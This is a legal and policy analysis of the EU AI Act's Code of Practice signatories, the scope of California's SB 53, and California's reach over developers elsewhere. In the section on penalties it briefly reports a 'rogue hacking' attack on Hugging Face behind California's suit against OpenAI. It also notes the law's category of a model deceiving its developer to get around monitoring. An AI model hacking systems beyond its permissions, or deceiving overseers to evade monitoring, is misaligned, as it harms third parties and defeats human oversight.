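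Meta refused to sign the code for general-purpose models but signed the Commission's second code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers the Act's separate duties to mark and label such content. By 18 November 2026 the second code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026), many of them companies such as Lufthansa that use AI rather than build it. xAI is not on the list, and Amazon, which signed the code for general-purpose models, is missing from the section for providers. The companies seem to have judged the two codes separately. The marking duties apply to Amazon and xAI whether or not they signed.

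### The Chinese developers

No Chinese developer was on the first list in August 2025 or on the list a year later. None of the nine in the table seems to have said publicly why, or even that it had decided against signing. Unlike with Meta, outsiders can't tell whether these companies considered the code and refused to sign or had no interest in it.

Zhang Ying (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article republished by the business site Huxiu, discusses why Chinese model developers were also missing from the code on AI-generated content. The only Chinese signatory she named was the computer maker Lenovo. In her analysis, a company that signs to expand in Europe might run into Chinese limits on sending the weights of frontier models abroad, while a company that stays out faces higher compliance costs in Europe and loses its say in how the rules develop.

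This is a plausible account of the companies' interests, but Zhang cites no statement from any of them. She also treats Chinese frontier models with 70 billion parameters or more as having systemic-risk duties, whereas the Act bases its presumption of systemic risk on training compute.

Signing would bring little benefit for some Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 appears to qualify for the open-source exception and to fall below the systemic-risk threshold. If so, only the copyright chapter would be of practical use for R1. Alibaba and others that also sell closed models through an API would benefit more from signing, because the documentation duties apply to those models in full. This does not establish why either company has not signed.

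Their absence has not kept the AI Office away, since Chinese companies also received its information requests, as Arab48 (2026) noted.

### What a signature changes

A provider that signs can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties. The European Commission promised signatories streamlined compliance in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). In practice, the AI Office concentrates on checking whether signatories do what they committed to, which is easier for both sides than arguing from the Act's general wording. However, the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the Act.

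A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by "other adequate means", which the Commission's FAQ partly defines. The provider reports its measures to the AI Office and explains why they are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about what it is doing. These requests may cover changes made to a model throughout its life.

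The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. Meta does not have to follow any particular measure, but if it uses a gap analysis, it will have to explain each departure from the Code. Where Kaplan is right that a measure exceeds the Act, Meta can say so and do less than Google. For all the other measures, Meta gains nothing by refusing and has to write its own justification.

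Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act gives no figure for the reduction, and the maximum fine is the same for everyone. The Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking a commitment in the Code, and would have to show that the company broke the Act.

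Early signatories also got some leeway. The Code came out less than a month before the duties began, so the AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Signatories also sit on a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Meta has no seat, although the Office may end up judging Meta's measures against interpretations discussed there.

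The AI Office's staffing will partly determine how much extra scrutiny companies outside the Code receive. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission had proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited resources on the few providers of the most capable models. Under that approach, a signatory with a very capable model would get more attention than a non-signatory with a modest one. This fits the first months, in which the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic most closely. Both signed the Code, but their security incidents appear to have mattered more.

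Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The law does not require them to sign, and Meta's refusal shows that a large American company can decline. But the Commission has made refusing more work, which would burden a company with a small legal team more than it burdens Meta.

A signature can also matter less over time. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version, so the present signatures cover only the text of July 2025. Once European standards exist, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover, whether or not it signed the Code. A company that does not want to sign can wait for the standards, but until then it must satisfy the AI Office by its own means.

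### Does the list show how far the Act reaches?

The signatures are arguably a measure of the EU's reach. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code even though it is voluntary, and some complained about it as they did so. They would have had little reason to sign if they thought that the Act did not apply to them or that the Commission would never enforce it. Chinese companies are the largest group that has not signed, and the Commission has less leverage over many of them.

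The list of signatories does not show which developers the Commission can reach. Meta has not signed, but it has hundreds of millions of European users and a subsidiary in Ireland, so the Commission can reach it about as easily as it can reach Google.

The Commission lets companies sign the Code if they might provide a general-purpose model in future, so a signature does not prove that a company has a model on the EU market today. The information requests went to a little over 30 companies, but the Code has only 22 signatories, even counting xAI. At least eight or nine recipients therefore had not signed, yet the AI Office evidently considered them providers under the Act.

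The list of signatories shows how companies chose to prove compliance. It is only indirect evidence of who is bound, and better evidence of cooperation. An executive with the authority to commit the company signs the code, which gives the AI Office specific promises to check. Those promises are useful when a developer has no offices in Europe, because the Commission's other means of pressure are weak there. But these developers also have the least to lose by not signing, and so far few of the large ones have signed.

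Meta may provide an early test of how the Commission treats a large company that has not signed the Code. On 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse AI agent (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*). Meta launched the Muse models in 2026, so they do not get the extra time that older models have. Unless Meta signs first, it will have to show by its own means that the model behind the agent complies.

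## Which developers are large enough for California's SB 53?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are almost certainly large enough for all of SB 53's duties to apply to them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have far more revenue than the law requires, but outsiders can't easily tell whether each has trained a large enough model. Mistral probably hasn't trained one. A few well-funded start-ups might have, in which case some of the duties would apply to them. The law doesn't require companies to register, and it doesn't provide for a public list of those it covers.

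The definitions are in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the act.

### The definitions

SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output". A model built only to predict protein shapes is therefore outside the law, however much compute its developer used. Coverage under the AI Act depends instead on the generality a model displays, but the difference is unlikely to matter for any well-known chat model.

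The 10^26 threshold for a frontier model counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid it by training in a different number format. Compute used for later training and other material modifications also counts. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. SB 53 does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission wants providers to count.

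A developer that has only begun training is judged by how much compute it intends to use. A start-up that begins a run planned to reach 1.5 × 10^26 is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. If it abandons the run at 4 × 10^25, its position is unclear, because it started training such a model but no longer intends to finish. Frontier developer status also does not expire, so a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 would still be a frontier developer in 2030, even if it had made only small models since.

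For a large frontier developer, the $500 million test uses gross revenue in the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with control over both. Three features of this test matter in practice:

- All revenue counts, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Meta's advertising sales are enough on their own.
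- Investment and market value don't count. A start-up that investors value at $30 billion is not a large frontier developer if it has no sales.
- The test looks back a year. A company whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2027.

A minority investor is an affiliate only if it has control, a term the act does not define. Google's revenue would therefore usually not count toward that of a start-up in which it holds a minority stake, but it would if Google bought the start-up outright.

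### What each tier has to do

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, with basic facts | Yes, also with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
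| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about compliance with its own framework |
| Not retaliate against employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties under section 22757.15 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

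The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of this concerns danger, and a smaller developer could fit it on one page. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, assigns the internal whistleblower channel to all frontier developers, but the act requires it only of large ones.

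Most of the duties apply only to frontier models, so a covered company can also make models that need no report. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a transparency report for gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. Incident reports for such models are also voluntary. The whistleblower rules, however, cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, so they would protect an OpenAI employee who works on risk and warns the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger from gpt-oss.

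### Who can be penalised

Section 22757.15 penalises large frontier developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow their own framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and released it without the required report would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek a penalty from it under this section.

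California's attorney general might be able to act against smaller developers under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which has no revenue threshold and covers business practices that are unlawful under another statute. SB 53 also provides that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law. But a court might conclude that the legislature deliberately spared smaller developers from penalties. Nobody seems to have tested the question.

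Attorney General Rob Bonta has already chosen the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53's penalties in his case against OpenAI, the best-known large developer. He sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites that law and the state's public-nuisance law. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

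SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may be part of the reason. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack on Hugging Face harmed computer systems. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can also count, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The state may find it easier to prove an unfair business practice.

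### Applying the thresholds

The table applies both thresholds to the main American and European developers. Revenue is for 2025, which determines a company's tier in 2026. The exceptions are Microsoft, whose figure is for its financial year to June 2025, and Nvidia, whose figure is for its financial year to January 2026.

| Developer | A model above 10^26? | Revenue with affiliates | Safety framework | Likely tier |
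|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Estimated: yes, GPT-4.5 | Estimated: about $13 billion | Known: Preparedness Framework | Large |
| Anthropic | Unknown, but its framework implies yes | Estimated: several billion dollars | Known: Frontier Compliance Framework | Large |
| Google | Unknown, very probably yes | Known: about $400 billion | Known: Frontier Safety Framework | Large |
| xAI | Estimated: yes, Grok 3 | Estimated: over $10 billion, mostly SpaceX's | Known: Risk Management Framework | Large |
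| Meta | Unknown for Muse; estimated below for Llama 4 | Known: about $200 billion | Known: Frontier AI Framework | Probably large |
| Microsoft | Unknown; MAI-1-preview probably below | Known: about $280 billion | Known: Frontier Governance Framework | Uncertain |
| Amazon | Unknown | Known: about $700 billion | Known: Frontier Model Safety Framework | Uncertain |
| Nvidia | Unknown for the newest; estimated below for Nemotron-4 | Known: over $200 billion | Known: a frontier risk assessment policy | Uncertain |
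| Mistral | Estimated: no | Estimated: below $500 million | Unknown | Probably none |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Estimated: little or none | Unknown | Basic duties at most |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Estimated: far below $500 million | Unknown | Basic duties at most |

Companies labeled "uncertain" have enough revenue to be large frontier developers, but it is unclear whether they have used enough compute. If they have not, SB 53 does not cover them at all.

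Some of the estimates come from simple arithmetic. Microsoft said it trained MAI-1-preview, its August 2025 text model, on about 15,000 H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, the chips would need more than six months to reach 10^26 operations, longer than most training runs. Nvidia trained its 2024 model Nemotron-4, which has 340 billion parameters, on about 9 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12), or 1.8 × 10^25, operations. Both companies have released newer models since, so these figures only show that the older ones were below the threshold.

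Mistral's case is clearer. It reported training Mistral Large 3, its flagship of December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s for this purpose. They would need over two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Mistral's revenue is growing quickly, and its chief executive said in January 2026 that he expected more than €1 billion for the year. If that happens, Mistral will pass the revenue test in 2027, and one sufficiently large training run would then make it a large frontier developer straight away. (Whether California could enforce the law against a company in Paris is a separate problem.)

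The lower tier is for developers that can afford to train a frontier model before they have sold much, as two start-ups could. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding staff, data and failed runs. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised about $3 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has raised about $2 billion. There is no public evidence that either has trained a frontier model.

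A published framework is some evidence that a company considers itself a large frontier developer. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 specifically to meet SB 53, so it evidently considers itself one. Most of the other documents in the table are weaker evidence because they started as voluntary policies, several of them after companies made safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Amazon, for example, would probably have a framework whether or not it had crossed the 10^26 threshold. Transparency reports have the same weakness, because the act lets a developer use its ordinary system card (the document that describes a model's tests and limits) as the report, and OpenAI and others were already publishing system cards before SB 53.

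### Why outsiders often can't check

Outsiders usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. They multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, or they multiply the size of the model by the amount of training data. Developers of open-weight models often publish enough for at least one of these methods, but developers of closed models mostly don't. Nobody seems to have published compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Developers also use more reinforcement learning than before, so even a good estimate of the original training run can miss a large part of the total.

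Outside analysts disagree about the law's scope. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that, on outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* claims that no current model does, because 10^26 operations is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, but it also counts five to eight companies under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings' two claims are inconsistent, since the law doesn't cover a company that has neither trained nor started training a frontier model. The claim about training runs is also wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is less than three times the compute of a model that was already a year old when SB 53 passed. The count of five to eight companies is more plausible.

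SB 53 does little to settle such disputes, because transparency reports don't have to include training compute, and a developer can comply fully without publishing the figure that brought it under the law. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, so officials may know which companies consider themselves covered. But the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual incident reports, which start in 2027, will be anonymised.

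Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism concerns companies known to be covered, but it applies at least as strongly to a company that quietly decides it is below the threshold, since nobody outside would expect it to publish anything. The Attorney General could demand the company's training records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

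### The yearly review

The legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. Under section 22757.14, the state's Department of Technology, which carries out the yearly review, must aim for definitions that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It must also prefer simple tests that a company can apply to itself before it starts training.

It's hard to satisfy all of these. Developers can estimate compute before training, but outsiders usually can't check the figure afterwards. Capabilities are easier for outsiders to check, since they can test a released model, but the developer can't be sure of them in advance. Revenue is easy to check for a listed company like Alphabet and harder for a private one like Anthropic, and it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is. Requiring developers to publish their training compute would make the current test verifiable without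 changing the threshold, although companies would probably object that the figure is a trade secret.

SB 53 allows the California Department of Technology only to advise the legislature on updating the definition, although Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the department can make the update itself. The department invited comments from the public and industry until 1 June 2026 (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). In August, the state's register showed no filing for the department's first report (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the department does not appear to have published any recommendations by the end of November.

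On 18 November Governor Newsom released other recommendations, in a report by the state's Government Operations Agency written with advice from four outside experts. It proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the standards covered every AI company, the 10^26 threshold would matter much less. The proposals may be narrower than that, because CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the proposed duty to demonstrate a shutdown would apply to developers of large systems. The report also recommends that developers disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, which is different from training compute. None of these recommendations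 is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will take office in January.

California's decision about which companies SB 53 covers may affect other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats that decision as one of the main open questions in implementing the law, and notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

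### The case for a narrow test, and against it

SB 53's present scope is a late compromise. The bill's author narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the compute threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation with the Department of Technology's advisory role. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the amended text to 5 September and the Senate's final approval, by 29 votes to 8, to 13 September.

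The committee defends the two tiers by arguing that companies with more resources can carry heavier duties, but that every company at the frontier should report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The compute threshold exempts most start-ups and universities, whose paperwork would do little for safety. It is also simple to apply, since a company planning a run of 10^24 operations knows without legal advice that it is far below the line. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the limited scope but says the law's value depends on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date.

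The main objection to SB 53's compute threshold is that compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Newsom raised it in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. He warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less harm than it would have under SB 1047, which could have prohibited a release.

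The committee's analysis of the bill names DeepSeek's R1 as a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. R1 is not a frontier model under the bill unless DeepSeek used about thirty times that much compute in later training, which is very unlikely.

Distillation could widen the gap, since a developer could train a large model and, as Curl notes, distil it into a smaller one that has similar capabilities but falls below the threshold. Training the large model would still make the developer a frontier developer, so it would avoid only the transparency report for the smaller model, provided it never deployed the large one. A different company that trained a small model on the large one's outputs would have no duties. Curl suggests that the department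 may need to count the larger model's compute, though he admits that tracing it would be difficult.

The revenue test can also cover companies it shouldn't. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models and has revenue far above $500 million. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough model for a customer-service chatbot, and the original developer's compute counted towards Airbnb's total, Airbnb could become a large frontier developer. Curl proposes limiting the definition to companies with a substantial AI business.

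The legislature accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting is reasonable only if somebody notices when these models begin to pose that risk, and SB 53's mandatory reports won't cover models below 10^26 operations.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more developers over it. If the price per operation halved every two years, a run that now costs $140 million would cost about $35 million after four years, and companies well behind the leaders could afford it. Raising the threshold would exempt those companies, but it would also leave out more efficient models like R1,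 so changing the number alone can't fix both problems.

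## Can California bind developers based in other states and countries?

California can probably enforce SB 53 against a developer elsewhere that offers a frontier model to Californians. It probably can't enforce the law against a foreign developer whose only connection with the state is a model that people there can download. This distinction comes from how California courts read statutes and from two limits in the US Constitution, not from the text of SB 53. Courts developed these rules in cases about overtime pay, online shopping, pork and paintings. None of those cases concerned SB 53, so any answer is a prediction.

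### What the text leaves out

The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces applies to any "person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", although law firms often describe the law as applying to companies that do business in California. Other Californian laws do have a territorial condition, such as the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies only to a company that "does business in the State of California". A developer in Seattle with no Californian customers, staff or suppliers would probably be outside the privacy law, but it would meet SB 53's definition as soon as it began training a large enough model.

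SB 53 comes closest to a territorial rule in its whistleblower provisions. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask for an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly occurred, or where the employer "resides or transacts business". This determines which Californian court hears the request, but doesn't limit which developers have to comply.

Read literally, SB 53 covers a laboratory in Seoul that trains a frontier model in Korea for Korean customers only, but a California court is very unlikely to read it that way.

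### The presumption against reaching outside the state

California's courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern events outside the state. They set this presumption aside only if the legislature clearly expressed the opposite intention, or if they can reasonably infer it from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Oracle, a software company then headquartered in Redwood Shores, California, employed instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked in several states. They sued for unpaid overtime. The court held that California's overtime law protected them on the days they worked in California. It rejected their claim under the Unfair Competition Law for work in other states. Oracle had decided in California that instructors were not entitled to overtime,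 but the court held that the unlawful act was the failure to pay, not the adoption of a mistaken policy. The agreed facts did not show that the failure to pay happened in California.

For SB 53, the important question is therefore where the breach happens, which may not be where the developer is headquartered. Most breaches of SB 53 are omissions, and an omission has no obvious location. Suppose a company in Austin releases a frontier model to customers across the US without publishing a transparency report. The company could argue that the omission happened in Austin, where its staff would have written the report. The state could reply that the duty arises when a developer deploys a model, that the company deployed this one partly in California, and that Californian users went without the report. The state's argument seems stronger.

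If the model has no Californian users, the state has a much weaker basis for applying its law to an outside developer. It could argue that a failure to report an incident happens in California, because the Office of Emergency Services should have received the report there. But if that were enough, any state could apply its laws to anyone in the world by requiring reports to its own officials.

California's best argument is the purpose of the law. A model that escapes its developer's control in Texas could harm Californians even if the developer never offered it to them. SB 53 counts deaths and damage towards catastrophic risk wherever they occur, and it requires courts to construe it liberally. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the developers it targets by the power and cost of their models. But none of this clearly expresses an intention to regulate conduct outside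 California. The court in *Sullivan* also said it would avoid a reading that raised serious constitutional questions if the language reasonably allowed another one. A court could easily read "person" in SB 53 as a person whose relevant conduct has some connection with California.

The same limit applies to the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using against OpenAI. That case is unlikely to settle much about developers based outside California, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

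### When a California court can hear the case

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. A company can be sued over anything in the states where it is "at home", normally where it is incorporated and where it has its main office. In any other state, the claim must arise from or relate to the company's own dealings with that state, and hearing the case there must be reasonable. California's jurisdiction statute goes as far as the Constitution allows, so its courts apply only the constitutional test.

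The main recent case on internet companies is *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy from an online shop. Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, allegedly put tracking software on his phone without telling him and used the data to build consumer profiles, which it sold. Shopify argued that it operated everywhere and had not aimed its conduct at California, where only 8% of its merchants were. A trial court and three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that it could not be sued there, but a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that it could. The larger panel held that a company can target a state without treating it differently from other states, as long as its dealings there are its own choice and not accidental.

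Shopify objected that this could expose it to lawsuits in all 50 states. The court accepted that it might, but saw nothing unfair in that if Shopify behaved the same way in every state. One judge dissented, arguing that Shopify had not expressly aimed its conduct at California. Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticized the ruling in a post titled *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025). Thirty states and the District of Columbia had supported Briskin's side on jurisdiction, which suggests that attorneys general consider this power useful.

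*Briskin* was a private lawsuit in a federal court, and Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind California's own courts, where the Attorney General would normally sue. But other state courts have reasoned similarly. Vermont's highest court let the state sue Meta over the design of Instagram, in one of a coordinated set of cases by 42 attorneys general (Claims Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). Meta asked the US Supreme Court whether a "forum-agnostic" business model was enough for jurisdiction (SCOTUSblog, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*). The Court declined to hear the appeal in May 2026 (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed*, 2026). A refusal to hear an appeal sets no precedent, so the Court could still adopt a narrower rule in a later case.

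### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer from this that states may not restrict that commerce in certain ways, even when Congress has passed no law. This limit is known as the dormant Commerce Clause, and its main rule is that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses to protect its own. SB 53 would be hard to challenge on this ground because it imposes the same duties on a developer in Seattle as on one in San Francisco, and most of the companies it burdens are Californian.

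An outside developer would more likely argue that California was regulating what happens elsewhere. Pork producers made a broad version of this argument against a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small stalls, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would initially bear most of the cost of complying, which the producers estimated would raise farm production costs by 9.2%. They wanted an almost automatic ban on state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected this and held that companies that choose to sell in several states must normally comply with the laws of each. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) treats the decision as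 a general narrowing of the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine.

Courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Developers would struggle to show this for SB 53, because a transparency report costs very little compared with a training run costing over $100 million.

The most useful precedent for an outside developer is the Ninth Circuit's *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015). California required a 5% royalty to the artist when someone resold a work of art, if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. Artists and their estates sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay for unpaid royalties. The court struck out the part about where the seller lived and left the rest of the law in place. It gave the example of a Californian with a second home in New York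 who buys a sculpture there and later sells it there to a friend. California could not regulate that sale merely because she lived in California.

*Sam Francis* may have become weaker since 2015. It relied on *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), which the Supreme Court later interpreted in *Ross* as a case about discrimination. But the pork law in *Ross* applied only to sales in California, so the decision is a poor guide to what a state may do about transactions that take place entirely elsewhere. A developer with no users in California could still rely on *Sam Francis*.

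### Four developers

A developer headquartered in San Francisco has almost no territorial defence. California's courts can hear any claim against it, and its staff would prepare, or fail to prepare, the required documents in the state. The case is harder if the company trains a model in Texas and offers it only in Japan. Even then, *Sam Francis* probably doesn't help the developer, because SB 53 doesn't regulate the terms of the Japanese sales. It requires a Californian company to publish information and report to a Californian agency, which is much closer to regulating conduct within the state.

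A developer based in Washington state or Texas may have staff and users in California. Microsoft, Amazon and perhaps xAI, since SpaceX bought it, are in roughly this position. California's courts can hear claims connected with what such a company does in California, but not every claim against it, so whether California can bind the company can vary from one duty to the next.

| Situation | Connection with California | Does SB 53 probably apply? |
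|---|---|---|
| No transparency report for a model offered nationwide | Californian users | Yes |
| No transparency report for a model offered only to customers in Texas | None, apart from the company's other business | Doubtful |
| Unreported incident that injures Californians | Harm in the state | Yes |
| Unreported incident inside a data centre in Texas | The agency that should have received the report | Doubtful |
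| False statement about catastrophic risk on the company's website | Californian customers who rely on it | Probably |
| Retaliation against an employee who works in San Francisco | Work in the state | Yes |
| Retaliation against an employee who works in Austin | None | Probably not |

The rows about employees follow *Sullivan* most closely, because that case also depended on where people worked. The doubtful rows may matter less in practice than they seem to, because a large developer that must publish a safety framework for the model it sells in California has little reason to write a different one for a model it sells only in Texas.

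A European laboratory is in a similar position with respect to an API that it opens to Californians. It sells access as part of its regular business, and it usually knows from billing addresses where its customers are. Having few customers in California would not be much of a defence. In a case that *Briskin* relied on, the Supreme Court allowed a libel suit against *Hustler* magazine in New Hampshire, although less than 1% of its US circulation was there. Selling through an American cloud service might not protect the laboratory either. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals by Audi and Volkswagen, which wanted to limit when American state courts can hear claims against foreign manufacturers that sell through a US distributor (Chiem 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Audi, VW Bid To Limit Calif. Jurisdiction*). The argument for a cloud service would be similar, though it is not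 quite the same as a car distributor.

A European laboratory can avoid most of California's requirements by refusing Californian accounts. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. An API provider usually can, so on this view it has little reason to object to following California's rules for Californian customers.

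Collecting a penalty would be harder than winning the case. If the laboratory has no assets in the US, California would need a foreign court's help, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. SB 53 doesn't authorise the Attorney General to block a model. He could ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, but that is also of limited use against a company with nothing in the state. The laboratory's American customers and business partners may not want a supplier that ignores a court order, and they could put more pressure on it than the penalty would.

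A foreign laboratory whose only contact with the state is a downloadable model is the hardest for California to reach. Publishing weights counts as deploying under SB 53, but jurisdiction is an obstacle. In a 1997 case that *Briskin* left standing, the Ninth Circuit held that a company in Florida could not be sued in Arizona just because people in Arizona could see its website. The court required "something more" to show that the company had directed its activity at the state. A laboratory that uploads weights to a public repository usually earns nothing from the downloads, doesn't know which of them come from California, and has no control over the copies.

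Paid support contracts with Californian companies, or licence fees from them, could supply the missing connection. General efforts to attract American users probably would not be enough. In one copyright case, the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against a video site in Hong Kong partly because the site had set up its servers so that its pages loaded faster in the US. But copyright is federal law, which lets a court consider a foreign company's contacts with the whole country. SB 53 is state law, so only contacts with California would count. If the laboratory also sells API access to Californians, it is in the same position as the European one, at least for the models it sells that way.

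### What California's silence gains and loses

New York's legislature did include a territorial clause when it passed its frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". The state amended the Act substantially before its start date of 1 January 2027.

With wording like this, a developer in Texas can work out how to stay outside the law, by keeping its development work out of New York and refusing customers there. The clause also makes it easier for the state to argue that the legislature meant to cover outside developers with users in New York, since "deployed in part" describes them exactly. The clause helps the state less with downloadable models. A model running on a laptop in Brooklyn is operating partly in New York, so the clause seems to cover it, but a New York court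 would still need jurisdiction over the foreign laboratory that made it, and a state can't extend its courts' constitutional power by widening a definition.

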